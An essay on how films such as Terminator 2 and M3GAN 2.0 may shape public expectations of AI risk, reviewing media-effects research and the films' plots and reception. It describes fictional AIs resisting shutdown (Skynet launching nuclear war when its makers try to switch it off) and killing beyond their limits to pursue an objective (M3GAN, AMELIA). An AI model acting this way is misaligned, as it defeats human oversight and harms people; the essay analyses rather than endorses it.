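# Fiction about hostile and redeemed machines, and public attitudes to AI risk: Terminator 2 and after

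## How a story could change what people expect of AI

Fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) is older than the technology. The word "robot" comes from a Czech stage play of 1920, Karel Čapek's *Rossum's Universal Robots*, and writers and film-makers have since invented many thinking machines, often murderous and sometimes kind. *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models* (Stein and Banks, 2023) points out that most people still meet robots only through the media, so psychologists and communication researchers have asked whether fictional machines shape what the public expects of real ones. The question bears on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes harm on a very large scale. Many people have seen this possibility portrayed in films, but few have any experience by which to judge it.

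Some of these stories contain a redemption arc, in which a character introduced as dangerous comes to protect people or to act on moral grounds. The best-known example spans two films. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a military AI that has started a nuclear war against humanity, sends a killer robot back in time to murder the mother of a future resistance leader. The robot is a model called the T-800, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), another T-800 arrives to protect her son, while Skynet remains the enemy. The main theories of media influence differ on how seeing both films should affect a person's expectations of real AI.

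### Routes from a story to a belief

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to media portrayals gradually shapes beliefs about the real world. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in 1976 with television in mind, and the standard example is crime. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, crime is at least ten times as common in prime time as in life. *A First Look*, a textbook of communication theory, gives as a typical finding that heavy viewers think 5% of society works in law enforcement, while light viewers think 1% does. Heavy viewers are also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called the mean world syndrome. If the theory holds for machines, seeing killer robots in forty films should shape people's beliefs more than how any one of those films ends.

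Transportation is the state of being absorbed in a single story, which researchers think makes the story's message more persuasive. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe it as attention, emotion and mental imagery focused on the story's events, and give the example of someone who reads late into the night and then finds it strange to return to the normal world. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed the questionnaire that most later studies use. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, people who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its protagonists. The direction of that link is uncertain because people reported their own absorption. Green and Appel note that a story that contradicts a reader's own experience can provoke criticism and break the absorption,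 so prior agreement with a story may cause some of the absorption that appears to persuade people.

Parasocial contact means meeting members of a group, or a kind of machine, only through media, with effects like those of real contact. A viewer who knows no gay men might watch the makeover series *Queer Eye* and come to think differently of gay men in general. *Tidying Up Attitudes, Queer Eye Style* (Yao, Ellithorpe and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways this could happen. Only one, how socially attractive viewers found the people on screen, significantly linked watching to attitudes toward gay men. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas, Bessarabova and Massey, 2020), which covered 79 cases and 21,857 people, found that positive contact through media was associated with less prejudice (r = −.23) and negative contact with more (r = .31). These correlations are modest,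 on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation, and the difference in strength between the two was not statistically significant. A viewer of both Terminator films has had both kinds of contact, and the effects might roughly cancel if contact changes attitudes to machines as it does attitudes to social groups, which is a large "if".

*The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (Schiappa, 2023) lists three things that can change attitudes when people encounter a group through media: characters they find likeable or trustworthy, new information about the group, and seeing people like themselves get along with its members. A film in which a boy befriends a robot has all three.

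A mental model is a person's working picture of what a thing is and how it behaves. *Optimus Primed* (2020), a study of how Americans picture robots, gives an example of how screen robots could shape one. Someone who keeps seeing silver, humanlike robots on screen comes to think of robots as silver and humanlike. If those robots are often violent, the person also links violence with that appearance. When the person later meets a real silver robot, its appearance leads them to expect violence, even though the robot has done nothing to suggest it.

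That last step is an example of priming, which means bringing a subject to mind just before a question, which may affect the answer. A newspaper primes its readers if it prints a red-eyed metal skull above an article on AI and then polls them on whether AI is dangerous. The effect lasts only a short time, so priming can distort a survey without changing what anybody believes the following week.

### How strongly stories persuade

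Stories generally change people's beliefs and attitudes by small amounts. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled earlier studies and found that exposure to a story was associated with beliefs that matched it (r = .17, from 7,376 people) and with matching attitudes (r = .19). If half of a group reads a story, and half of the whole group ends up holding the belief, an r of .17 means that about 58 in 100 readers hold it, compared with about 42 in 100 non-readers.

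Some of a story's effect lasts. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found that a single story still had a stronger effect than a non-narrative message when researchers measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour later. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 earlier reviews and found an overall advantage for stories, but mixed results when they were compared with statistics.

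Knowing that a story is made up apparently does little to reduce its influence. Appel and Maleckar gave 186 people a story introduced as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and it persuaded readers under all three labels. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results on whether fiction persuades differently from fact. People also pick up factual errors from fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which readers who knew the story was fictional still came away believing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

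Most of this research uses stories set in the here and now, and science fiction may have different effects. *Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read correct, false or neutral statements in either realistic or unrealistic stories, then took a general knowledge test. Readers of the unrealistic stories used less of the false information, probably because a fantastic setting makes it easier to classify what they read as fiction. They still used some of it, as Appel, Krause and colleagues stress in *Meaning Through Fiction*.

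This is the best general reason to expect killer-robot films to have little influence, but it only partly applies to them. The test covered facts about the present world, which a reader may already know or can look up, whereas nobody can look up whether a future military AI will turn on its makers. The Terminator films are also hard to classify as having a fantastic setting, since their time-travelling robots fight in the streets of contemporary Los Angeles.

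### Four predictions about a redeemed machine

A redeemed machine may reassure viewers by showing that a dangerous machine can be made good, through reprogramming or the company of decent people, so that they expect less danger from real AI. The idea of parasocial contact supports this, since a redemption arc adds a likeable member to a feared group. But the step from one machine to all of them is doubtful. Someone who warms to the hosts of *Queer Eye* knows that there are millions of other gay men, who resemble the hosts in the respect that matters. There is no such population of T-800s, so a viewer may well see the kind one as a lucky exception.

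A story could also create sympathy for a machine without changing beliefs about danger. Readers have been fond of Long John Silver for well over a century without revising their opinion of pirates. Green and Brock measured both what readers thought of the protagonist and what they believed about the world. Readers who were more absorbed in the story liked the protagonist more and held beliefs closer to the story's. But these two effects may not always occur together, especially when the lovable character and the frightening one are different machines in the same film, such as the T-800 and Skynet, so they need to be measured separately.

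A third view is that audiences remember the danger however the story ends. A machine can only be redeemed if it was dangerous, so a redemption arc has to show the threat. Cultivation theory and mental models both support this prediction, because they concern what audiences see repeatedly and which ideas they link, and a film that ends well may still link "AI" with "nuclear war" for two hours. But a mental model can also include "protector". Researchers would have to measure which association comes up first when someone hears "artificial intelligence", and the result could differ between a person who saw the 1991 film at twelve and one who knows only the poster.

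Finally, the story may have no effect, because viewers keep fiction apart from fact. Gander and colleagues argue that people mostly manage this. They remember where information came from, reason about whether it could be true, and label some things directly as fictional (most people know that unicorns are invented without recalling who told them). But Gander and colleagues also argue that fiction can shift beliefs and attitudes even when people know it is fiction, and they give the example of a reader who gets the idea from a novel that mental illness is contagious. So a viewer who knows that Skynet does not exist can still come to think that AI tends to turn out like Skynet. Given the general research, the claim that the story has no effect at all looks hard to defend. It is much more plausible that the effect is too small to notice beside those of the news and people's own use of AI.

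### What a study can measure

These predictions are easy to confuse because "attitudes to AI" covers at least four things. Anxiety about robots is a feeling, usually about being near one or dealing with one. Willingness to use a robot is an intention, and it depends on price and need as well as fear. The belief that AI could take over is a judgement about what might happen. Support for regulation is a political preference, which people can hold because of jobs or privacy without thinking about Skynet.

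A woman who looks after her elderly father might welcome a robot to lift him out of bed and not mind delivery robots on the pavement. She might also think that an AI in charge of weapons could one day turn on people, yet oppose new AI laws because she doubts that officials could enforce them. A survey would record low anxiety, high willingness, strong belief in a takeover and weak support for regulation. These views would be consistent. The lifting robot has one job and an off switch within reach, while she fears a different kind of system with far more power.

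Real respondents mix hope and fear in a similar way. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey whose participants expected AI to start having a positive effect on humankind in about four years and a negative one in about five.

A fall in anxiety after a film with a kind robot fits the reassurance and sympathy predictions equally well. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking people about AI takeover. Most ask about robots but not about takeover, which limits what even well-run studies can show about AI risk.

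### Viewing, attitudes and cause

If a survey finds that people who have seen many robot films worry less about AI, the films may have calmed them, or people who like technology may watch more of these films and have been calm already. If the survey finds the opposite, people who were already uneasy about AI may have sought out stories about it. Cultivation research has faced this difficulty for decades, and *A First Look* calls it perhaps the most daunting issue in the field. For example, living in a rough neighbourhood might make people afraid of crime and also keep them indoors at night, watching more television, so fear and viewing would be linked even if television didn't cause the fear. Researchers can adjust for age, sex or education, but not for differences they never measured.

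Recall surveys ask people which fictional robots they remember and compare the answers with their attitudes. These surveys have another problem of the same kind, because people who already like robots may find the friendly ones easier to remember.

Random assignment deals with this because viewers don't choose which film they watch. Appel and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 56 participants to watch either a full-length film about an old man and his service robot or a film without a robot. Enthusiasts and worriers then tend to be spread evenly across the two groups, so a later difference between the groups is evidence about the film's effect. With fewer than thirty people in each group, chance differences between them can still be considerable.

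Random assignment protects against confounding only in comparisons between the assigned groups. If the viewers who felt most for the robot are also the most willing to buy one, that is only a correlation, because their feelings weren't randomly assigned. An experiment with one film also provides little evidence about cultivation, which is supposed to take years, and it would be hard to find an adult control group that has never come across the Terminator. It is also unclear whether experiments overstate the effects of media. Banas and colleagues found stronger effects in experiments than in surveys, while Braddock and Dillard found that study design made no difference.

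A direct test of the four predictions would compare three groups. One would watch a story in which a dangerous machine becomes a protector, another would watch the same story with the machine hostile to the end, and a third would watch something without machines. Some weeks later, when any priming had worn off, all three groups would answer questions on all four outcomes. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so the evidence on redemption arcs has to come from studies that varied or measured something else.

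## Terminator 2: what the film shows

The machine in the 1984 film, a T-800, has no personality and hunts Sarah Connor, a young waitress, until she destroys it. The human resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, back in time to protect her. He fathers John, the resistance's future leader, and dies in the fight. James Cameron, who directed and co-wrote both films, thought of the T-800 as an unstoppable force and hardly as a character. He compares it to an earthquake or a heart attack in *James Cameron Terminator 2*, a two-part interview by the screenwriting teacher Syd Field.

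*Terminator 2* takes place in 1995. Sarah is in a psychiatric hospital after violent attempts to prevent the nuclear war she knows is coming, and John lives with foster parents. Skynet sends another assassin, the T-1000, a liquid-metal machine that can copy the shape and voice of people it touches. The resistance sends a T-800 with the same face as the killer from 1984. The film doesn't reveal at first which of the two is the protector. The T-800, a huge man who takes a biker's clothes, seems a more likely killer than the T-1000, which looks like a slim police officer. John finds out in a shopping mall, when the T-800 saves him from the T-1000. CinemaBlend's *Terminator Writer Gale Anne Hurd Explains Why A Crucial Ending Scene* reports that the trailers had given the switch away, so much of the first audience was probably less surprised than John.

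### From killer to protector

The T-800's most important change happens before the story starts. In 2029 the adult John Connor and his fighters reprogram a captured T-800 to protect him as a boy. To save money, Cameron dropped a nine-minute opening set in that year, so viewers learn of the reprogramming only when the machine explains it to John in a line or two of dialogue.

John soon discovers that the T-800 also has to obey him. He tells it to stand on one foot, and it does. Then he sets it on two men who came over only because they heard him shouting for help. It grabs one of them by the head, draws a gun and is about to fire when John stops it. Although its goal is to protect John, the machine nearly commits murder shortly after meeting him, because nobody has told it that other people matter.

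John forbids the T-800 to kill. When it asks why, he can't explain, and only insists that you just can't. The T-800 obeys the order literally, but John hasn't thought about other kinds of violence, and it uses them freely. When he takes it to free his mother from the hospital, it shoots a guard in both legs and remarks that he'll live. Later it drives back a large police force with tear gas.

In the 1991 cinema release, the T-800 can learn from the start, and it learns more the longer it spends with people. In the longer Special Edition, its ability to learn must first be switched on. It tells John that its processor is a learning computer, but that Skynet sets a switch to read-only when it sends a terminator out alone. John and Sarah remove the chip to change the setting. Sarah tries to destroy it, but John protects it. This was Schwarzenegger's favourite scene, and he fought to keep it.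 Co-writer William Wisher told Carr (2017) that the Special Edition material was in the script all along and was cut only during editing.

In the longer cut, Skynet sets its soldiers' chips to read-only because it doesn't trust them to learn. Sarah would rather smash the chip, but after arguing with John she agrees to take the risk of letting the machine learn. The cinema version omits this scene, so nobody has to make that decision, and the machine grows gentler simply by spending time with John. The longer cut is closer to real machine learning, in which engineers can train a neural network and then fix its settings before using it, much as the read-only switch does.

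John mostly teaches the Terminator manners. It learns slang, high-fives and, in the longer cut, an alarming smile. It also begins to ask its own questions, above all about why people cry. In a 1991 interview introduced by Hafford in *New Again*, Schwarzenegger said his character comes to understand certain feelings by observing people, although it could never cry.

At the climax, in a steel mill, the T-1000 falls into a vat of molten steel. John then throws in the remains of the 1984 machine, whose chip could otherwise lead to Skynet. The last such chip is in the T-800's head, so it asks to be destroyed. John begs it to stay, but Sarah lowers it into the steel.

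### Whether the machine is redeemed

*Terminator 2* contains no redemption, if redemption means that a wrongdoer comes to see the wrong and changes course. The machine that tried to murder Sarah in 1984 never repented and was destroyed at the end of the first film. The protector is another unit of the same model. Humans reprogrammed it before it met anyone in the story, so it doesn't turn against its old goals itself.

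Audiences, however, respond to the T-800's familiar face rather than to the fact that it is a different unit. Sarah panics when it comes to rescue her because it looks exactly like the machine that hunted her, and a viewer of the first film has the same reason to recoil. Over the next hour, she and the viewer learn to trust it. This is like watching a character reform, even though in the plot the machine has been reprogrammed.

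Most of the T-800's good behaviour comes from its instructions. The resistance programmed it to protect and obey John, and its refusal to kill begins as an order. It picks up slang, jokes and a curiosity about tears from spending time with John. These traits make it more likeable but no safer, because a machine that kills people could learn them too.

The Terminator's request to be destroyed is harder to interpret. Cameron told Syd Field that the machine is forbidden to kill but doesn't know why, has to work out the reason, and does so by the end. On this view, it asks to die because it has come to value human life. Sarah's closing narration supports this reading, since she reflects that if a machine can learn the value of a life, perhaps people can too.

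But the request also follows from the T-800's programming to keep John alive, since a surviving chip could bring back Skynet, which would try to kill him. Dijkstra (2015), in *Technology as Future Other*, a Leiden master's thesis on the Terminator and RoboCop films, sees free will in the way the machine starts to act against John's wishes, but concedes that these acts still serve its mission. The film has no scene in which the T-800 spares or helps somebody when neither its programming nor John's orders require it, so viewers can't settle whether it has a conscience or is only protecting John very thoroughly.

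Schwarzenegger recalled in the same 1991 interview that he was at one stage going to play both the hero and the villain, as identical terminators with different instructions. Cameron abandoned the idea, and the villain became a liquid-metal assassin instead. Wisher told The Ringer (2021), for its oral history of the film, that he had thought a fight between two Arnolds would be boring. The abandoned version would have made the power of programming much plainer than the finished film does, where the two machines look nothing alike. An audience watching identical machines, one murderous and one kind, could hardly have missed that the difference lay in their instructions.

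### Skynet and the man who builds it

Unlike the T-800, Skynet never changes sides. It becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, its makers try to shut it down, and it responds by starting the war. In the screenplay's opening narration, quoted by Rhizome, three billion people die. Nobody in the film tries to reason with Skynet, reprogram it or teach it. Sarah and John's only plan is to stop anyone from building it.

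Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne Systems, is the man who would build Skynet. He is a family man with no wish to hurt anybody. He is developing a new kind of microprocessor by studying the chip and severed arm of the 1984 machine, and he doesn't know what it will lead to. Sarah goes to his house to kill him but can't do it. When the T-800 explains the future to him, he accepts almost at once that he has to destroy his life's work, and he dies blowing up the laboratory.

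Skynet may not have full control of its own machines either. Cameron told Field that he imagined the machines of the future keeping the T-1000 locked away because even they feared what it might do. That idea is found more in his notes on the story than in the finished film, but the read-only switch in the longer cut suggests that Skynet, having escaped human control, has a similar worry about its own machines.

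### What a viewer could conclude about AI risk

Viewers can draw quite different expectations of real AI from the film. The table lists three reassuring conclusions followed by three alarming ones, with the parts of the plot that bear on each.

| A viewer could conclude that... | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| people can make a hostile machine safe by reprogramming it | The resistance does this to a T-800 | Nobody does it to Skynet, and the reprogrammed T-800 nearly shoots a bystander |
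| a machine becomes good in good company | The T-800 learns from John and grows curious about feelings | It already had orders to protect him, and the T-1000 also imitates people, in order to kill them |
| people can prevent an AI disaster | Sarah, John, Dyson and the T-800 destroy the research in time | They know about the danger only because machines have arrived from the future |
| an AI will fight back if people try to switch it off | Skynet starts a nuclear war for this reason | The T-800 asks people to destroy it |
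| well-meaning engineers can build a catastrophic AI | Dyson has no idea what his chip will become | He gives up the work as soon as he finds out |
| even a friendly machine is too dangerous to keep | The T-800's chip could lead to another Skynet | The danger comes from what people might build with the chip, not from the T-800's own intentions |

The first reassuring conclusion has the strongest support, but it applies only narrowly. Humans reprogram a machine they have already captured, during a war that has killed billions. No one in the story is ever in a position to correct Skynet, so the film doesn't show that engineers could simply correct a dangerous AI. The scene with the two men is also a warning, because the machine's new goal is the right one but still leaves out almost everything a decent person would consider.

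The second has the most emotional force, because viewers watch the friendship develop, but it is weak as a claim about AI. Skynet also learned, and became self-aware, before it turned on its makers, and more time with humans would presumably have made the T-1000 a better impostor. John's lessons improve the T-800 because it is already on his side.

The plot most directly supports the alarming conclusion that an AI may fight back when people try to switch it off. Skynet doesn't need to hate anyone to do this. Its makers threaten its existence, and it defends itself. The T-800 does the opposite. In the longer cut, it lets two people open its head and turn it off, even though one of them badly wants it dead. A viewer might conclude that the most important question about any AI is whether it will let people stop it, though no character says this.

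Dyson is the most believable part of the danger. He is a decent engineer, not a mad scientist, and the catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it. The time travel weakens this lesson because Dyson's chip comes from a machine that Skynet sent back. Skynet therefore partly causes its own invention, which couldn't happen in a real laboratory. Viewers can easily remember the engineer and forget the paradox, or decide that they can't learn anything about engineers from a story with such a paradox.

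Viewers can read the ending as hopeful or bleak. Sarah faces an unknown future with hope for the first time. Cameron shot a scene in which she is an old woman, Skynet never existed and John is a senator playing with his daughter in a park, but he replaced it with a shot of the road ahead. The road shot leaves viewers less certain that the danger is over, and later films bring the war back.

### Why Cameron made the villain a hero

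Cameron's main reason for the reversal had to do with violence, and none of his reasons was to reassure people about AI. He told Syd Field that after the first film, people fondly remembered Schwarzenegger spraying bullets and seemed to forget that he was the bad guy. This made Cameron nervous. He refused to make another film in which Schwarzenegger kicks in a door, shoots everyone and walks away, and he decided to make the sequel a story about why you can't kill people.

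He also enjoyed playing against the audience's expectations. The first film had made people fear a machine, and he told Field that it would be a coup to make them cry for one. According to The Ringer, he described the film as the story of a boy and the father he never had, with the T-800 as the Tin Man from *The Wizard of Oz*, who gets his heart.

Screen Rant argues that audiences readily accepted the T-800 as a hero because they already saw Schwarzenegger as one. In 1991 *Interview* magazine called him Hollywood's biggest and best-paid star, at a reported $15 million a film, and he had recently softened his image with comedies such as *Twins* and *Kindergarten Cop*. Schwarzenegger himself had doubts about the role. At a breakfast in Cannes, he told Cameron that he had a big problem with the script because he was playing the Terminator and didn't kill anybody. Cameron replied that nobody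 would expect it.

Viewers may have warmed to Arnold Schwarzenegger as much as to the T-800. The character had the face, voice and comic timing of an actor many of them had seen teaching a kindergarten class in *Kindergarten Cop* the year before. Real AI has no such history with the public, which is one reason not to assume that affection for the T-800 carries over to it.

Cameron also told The Ringer that the series is ultimately about the human tendency to become like machines, rather than about machines themselves. The plot supports this reading. While the T-800 is learning not to kill, Sarah sets out to assassinate a man who has done nothing wrong yet. Cameron and Wisher wanted each to take on the other's character, and the closing line is a lesson for humanity. A viewer who understood the film as Cameron meant it might come away thinking about cruelty without forming a new opinion about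 computers.

*Terminator 2* took about $520 million worldwide, making it the highest-grossing film of 1991 and the third-highest in history at the time. The first film had taken about $78 million, so the film with the T-800 as protector sold far more tickets than the one with it as killer. In the United States *Terminator 2* was rated R, which barred under-17s without an adult, but the opening week's audience was split about evenly between adults, teenagers and children, and companies aimed much of the merchandise at children. Many of these children must have known the T-800 as a friend before they saw it as a killer, the reverse of the order in which Cameron told the story.

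### How critics read the change

The critic Dan Persons offers the most hopeful reading. In his Reactor article *Terminator 2* (2024), he argues that John treats the T-800 as a fellow sentient being, and that their friendship opens a way for humans and machines to live together without either exterminating or enslaving the other. He finds Sarah's gradual trust in the T-800 important for the same reason. He admits that he may be reading too much into an action film and that Cameron spends little time on the idea.

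A bigger weakness in his case is that the T-800 must obey John, who enjoys making it stand on one foot, and that it is destroyed in molten steel at the end. The film makes it easy to imagine affection between a person and a machine, but not a partnership in which the machine could refuse orders.

In Mind Matters' *Terminator 2*, Gary Varner complains that the film barely takes its monster seriously, mocking it from the moment the T-800 walks naked into a biker bar and the women leer at it. He regards the first film as a horror story and the second as partly a parody of it, written to appeal to children. If he is right, the redemption arc loses much of its force, because viewers who have laughed at the machine from the start can't be very relieved to learn that it is safe.

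Varner has a point about the T-800, but the film's menace comes from the T-1000, which murders John's foster parents, and from Sarah's nightmare of a nuclear blast. Neither is played for laughs. The comedy may make the T-800 less frightening without reducing the fear of Skynet. Peter Travers and other reviewers in 1991 complained instead that the enormous amount of gunfire muddled the film's message about the value of life.

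Film scholars have written most about the machine as a father. They start from a speech in which Sarah watches her son John play with the T-800. She reflects that it would never leave him, hit him, get drunk or be too busy for him, and that it would die to protect him, which makes it the best of all the would-be fathers he has had. She begins her praise by saying that it would never stop, the quality that made the first T-800 terrifying, though this machine has a different purpose.

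Sue Short, whose book on cyborg films Dijkstra draws on, sees the speech as part of a wider pattern. In several such films of the early 1990s, machines acquire substitute families, at a time when unemployment, divorce and women's growing role at work had made people unsure how men ought to behave. In her view, these films were meant to convince audiences that a cyborg could protect the family instead of threatening it. On that reading, the T-800's story is largely about fathers, and its message about technology is part of that story. Daniel Dinello, whom Dijkstra also cites, finds that the conflict between humanity and technology is sharp in the first film but blurred in the second.

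Dijkstra is less convinced that the fear has gone. She argues that the film accepts the T-800 only as far as it adopts human habits and respects human superiority, and that it has to die because it comes too close to being human. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the plot, in which the T-800 has to die because the chip in its head could lead to Skynet. The chip would be just as dangerous in a machine that had learned nothing from humans. Her broader point still holds, since the film lets its audience love the machine and then removes it from the world.

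None of these readings of the film shows what audiences took from it. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a 2026 textbook chapter, Curtin sees the T-800 and the T-1000 as the good and bad sides of AI, and says that most viewers have remembered the apocalypse and the dangerous machines. That may well be true, given how often people mention Skynet when they talk about AI, but Curtin offers no evidence from viewers.

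## Later films and novels that redeem a dangerous machine

Dangerous machines turned good in fiction well before *Terminator 2* (1991). In Ted Hughes's children's book *The Iron Man* (1968), a metal giant that eats farm machinery later saves the Earth from a dragon. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL, the computer that killed most of a spaceship's crew, helps another crew escape. In the comedy *Short Circuit* (1986), a military robot is struck by lightning, comes to life and no longer wants to kill. So a later story about a reformed machine wasn't necessarily influenced by *Terminator 2*. Of the later works discussed here, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) shows the clearest influence, because its director named *Terminator 2* as his model.

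The stories differ in what makes the machine safe. In some, people rebuild it. In others, it chooses to change, turns out to be innocent, or stays good while a larger system goes bad. Each kind of plot has different implications for controlling real AI, though only surveys and experiments can show whether audiences notice them.

### M3GAN 2.0: a rebuilt machine with the same goal

In *M3GAN* (2023), the roboticist Gemma builds a lifelike doll to look after her orphaned niece, Cady. M3GAN's objective is to protect Cady, and she kills people who hurt the girl or get in the way. Gemma and Cady eventually destroy the doll. In the sequel, set two years later, a defence contractor has used M3GAN's stolen technology to build a military android, AMELIA, who turns on her makers. Gemma now campaigns for AI regulation, but she reluctantly brings M3GAN back to fight AMELIA. Time Out describes M3GAN returning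 first as a voice, then inside a sulky toy robot, and finally as an upgraded version of her old self. At the end she sacrifices herself to stop AMELIA.

Gerard Johnstone directed *M3GAN* and *M3GAN 2.0* and wrote the second. CinemaBlend's *M3GAN 2.0 Is Apparently Inspired By Terminator 2* quotes him telling *Empire* magazine that the first film was jokingly meant to be *The Terminator* with a doll instead of Schwarzenegger, so it felt right for the second to be *Terminator 2*, with an enemy who might be more powerful than M3GAN. In GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN 2.0 is more of a sci-fi action movie than a horror*, he also names *Short Circuit* as the kind of film he loves, so one of his models for a friendly killer robot predates *Terminator 2*.

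Johnstone reversed M3GAN's role to give her fans what they were asking for. Cameron's reason had been almost the opposite, since he was uneasy that audiences had enjoyed watching the T-800 kill. Johnstone told Gray, in *Director Gerard Johnstone on embracing a more ambitious tone for M3GAN 2.0*, that people came up to him after the first film's premiere feeling conflicted because they had wanted her to win. He said nobody feels that way about Freddy Krueger, and he sensed that everyone wanted M3GAN to have a second chance. He thought they sympathised because she followed her programming and he had never let her do anything purely malicious.

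Johnstone wanted M3GAN to become good without becoming human. According to Creative Screenwriting's *Megan Impossible*, he avoided making her fully self-aware in the sequel, and her programming still drives her. In the Motion Picture Association's *"M3GAN 2.0" Writer/Director Gerard Johnstone on Killer Tech, Callbacks, and Respecting Genre*, he describes her as an AI that is neither good nor bad and is just following an objective. That objective is still Cady's welfare. BFI's review *M3GAN 2.0* notes that Gemma expects M3GAN to help save humanity if that is best for Cady. Pursuing the same goal that led her to murder in the first film now makes M3GAN a hero, mainly because the greatest threat to Cady is another machine.

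M3GAN is much less safe than the T-800 in *Terminator 2*, where the resistance at least replaces the machine's goal. M3GAN keeps her goal and gets a better body. If saving Cady ever required Gemma's death, it isn't obvious what would stop M3GAN from killing her. Time Out's reviewer concludes that people probably can't trust M3GAN to help.

Gemma does control M3GAN's body for a while. Johnstone told the Motion Picture Association that M3GAN doesn't have one until halfway through the film, which worried the studio. For part of that time she is stuck in the toy, where she can complain but can't attack anyone. Gemma abandons this sensible precaution once AMELIA frightens her more than M3GAN does. The plot therefore implies that people will restrain a dangerous AI only until they need its full abilities against a worse one. This is probably the most realistic idea in the film, though Johnstone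 may not have intended it.

He prefers to compare AI with a child. He told Creative Screenwriting that he was asking what happens if people don't train AI properly, not telling them not to build it, and that they should raise an AI instead of training it like a dog. He calls AMELIA what M3GAN could have become if she had grown up differently. But M3GAN's upbringing was dreadful, since Gemma built her, ignored her and then tried to kill her. M3GAN spends most of the two years between the films in hiding, with nobody to raise her any better, and still comes back as a heroine.

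In a late twist, Gemma's boyfriend, who campaigns with her for AI regulation, turns out to have been steering AMELIA to set people against AI. The machine's apparent rebellion was at least partly his plot. The first film was a warning about leaving a child's emotional care to technology, and Flickering Myth's reviewer complains that the sequel at times goes out of its way to betray its themes.

The same producers' spin-off *SOULM8TE* portrays reprogramming much more darkly. According to Inverse's *Blumhouse's Ill-Fated M3GAN Spinoff Finally Has A Release Date* (2026), a widowed engineer tries to reprogram an android as his truly sentient soulmate, and bloodshed follows. Changing a machine's goals makes it safe only if the person doing it chooses good goals and knows how to install them.

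### Why M3GAN 2.0 did badly in cinemas

*M3GAN 2.0* cost about twice as much as the first film and earned little more than a fifth as much worldwide, according to The Numbers' *Box Office History for M3GAN Movies*. But its audience scores were slightly better than the first film's in TheWrap's opening-weekend reports, *'M3GAN' Surprises Box Office With $30 Million Opening* and *'F1' Speeds to $55.6 Million Opening; 'M3GAN 2.0' Crashes With $10.2 Million*. Critics were much harsher, as /Film's *5 Reasons Why M3GAN 2.0 Flopped At The Box Office* (2026) shows.

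| | *M3GAN* | *M3GAN 2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| US release | 6 January 2023 | 27 June 2025 |
| Production budget | $12 million | $25 million |
| Domestic opening weekend | $30.4 million | $10.2 million |
| Domestic total | $95.2 million | $24.1 million |
| Worldwide total | $181.8 million | $39.1 million |
| CinemaScore (grade from opening-night audiences) | B | B+ |
| Rotten Tomatoes audience score at opening | 79% | 85% |
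| Rotten Tomatoes critics' score | 93% | 57% |

Jason Blum, whose company Blumhouse produced both films, discussed the sequel's failure on the podcast *The Town* soon after the opening. TheWrap's *Jason Blum Gets Candid on Why He Thinks 'M3GAN 2.0' Failed* reports that he blamed changing too much, releasing the film in summer and rushing it. He said the studio had thought of M3GAN as a kind of Superman to whom it could do anything, including change her genre, season and looks and turn her from a bad guy into a good guy. He also doubted that the market could absorb so much horror, a more general reason that Film Stories' *M3GAN 2.0* put in its headline.

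Blum's remark about the bad guy is the only direct suggestion from the film's makers that the redemption arc itself put people off. He had a strong financial interest in getting the explanation right, but the studio made all these changes at once, so he could not tell which of them hurt the film.

Trade reporters pointed to other causes. The first film opened in January, when it had little competition, and a clip of its dancing doll had spread across TikTok. /Film doubted that anybody could have repeated such luck. The sequel opened against *F1*, a racing film with Brad Pitt, and finished the weekend fourth, also behind *How to Train Your Dragon* and *Elio*. A week later *Jurassic World Rebirth* took $92 million. Blumhouse was also struggling generally, and TheWrap noted that none of its cinema releases since the start of 2024 had earned more than $40 million domestically. Both TheWrap and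 /Film thought that horror fans didn't want an action comedy.

The weak box office of *M3GAN 2.0* does not show that audiences reject redeemed machines. People who skipped the film never saw M3GAN redeemed. At most they rejected the advertising, and the jokes, the reviews or competition from Brad Pitt's *F1* could have put them off. To show that the redemption arc was to blame, one would have to compare the film with a similar sequel, released on the same weekend, in which M3GAN kept killing. *Terminator 2* also turned its villain into a hero, and it far outsold the first film.

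The sequel also found viewers later, on streaming. Nielsen counted 115 million minutes viewed in the first week of October 2025, the most for any horror film that week, according to GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN 2.0 may have bombed theatrically* (2025). That equals just under a million complete viewings of a two-hour film. /Film reports that it then quickly topped Netflix's chart.

Neither these figures nor the cinema figures prove whether audiences wanted a kind M3GAN. Subscribers pay nothing extra to stream a film, so curiosity is enough reason to watch. The sequel's audience scores may be better because its opening crowd was about a third the size of the first film's and probably contained a larger share of devoted fans.

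### Machines that change by themselves

Brad Bird's animated film *The Iron Giant* (1999) adapts Hughes's book and moves it to Maine in 1957, amid Cold War fear of the Soviet Union. Bird pitched the film to Warner Bros. by asking what would happen if a gun had a soul. A huge robot falls from space with a dent in its head and no memory of its purpose, and a boy named Hogarth befriends it. The robot is a weapon, and its defences fire automatically at anything that looks like a gun, so it nearly kills Hogarth when he points a toy one at it. Hogarth tells the Giant that it can choose what it wants to be. When the army launches a nuclear missile that will destroy the town, the Giant flies up to intercept it.

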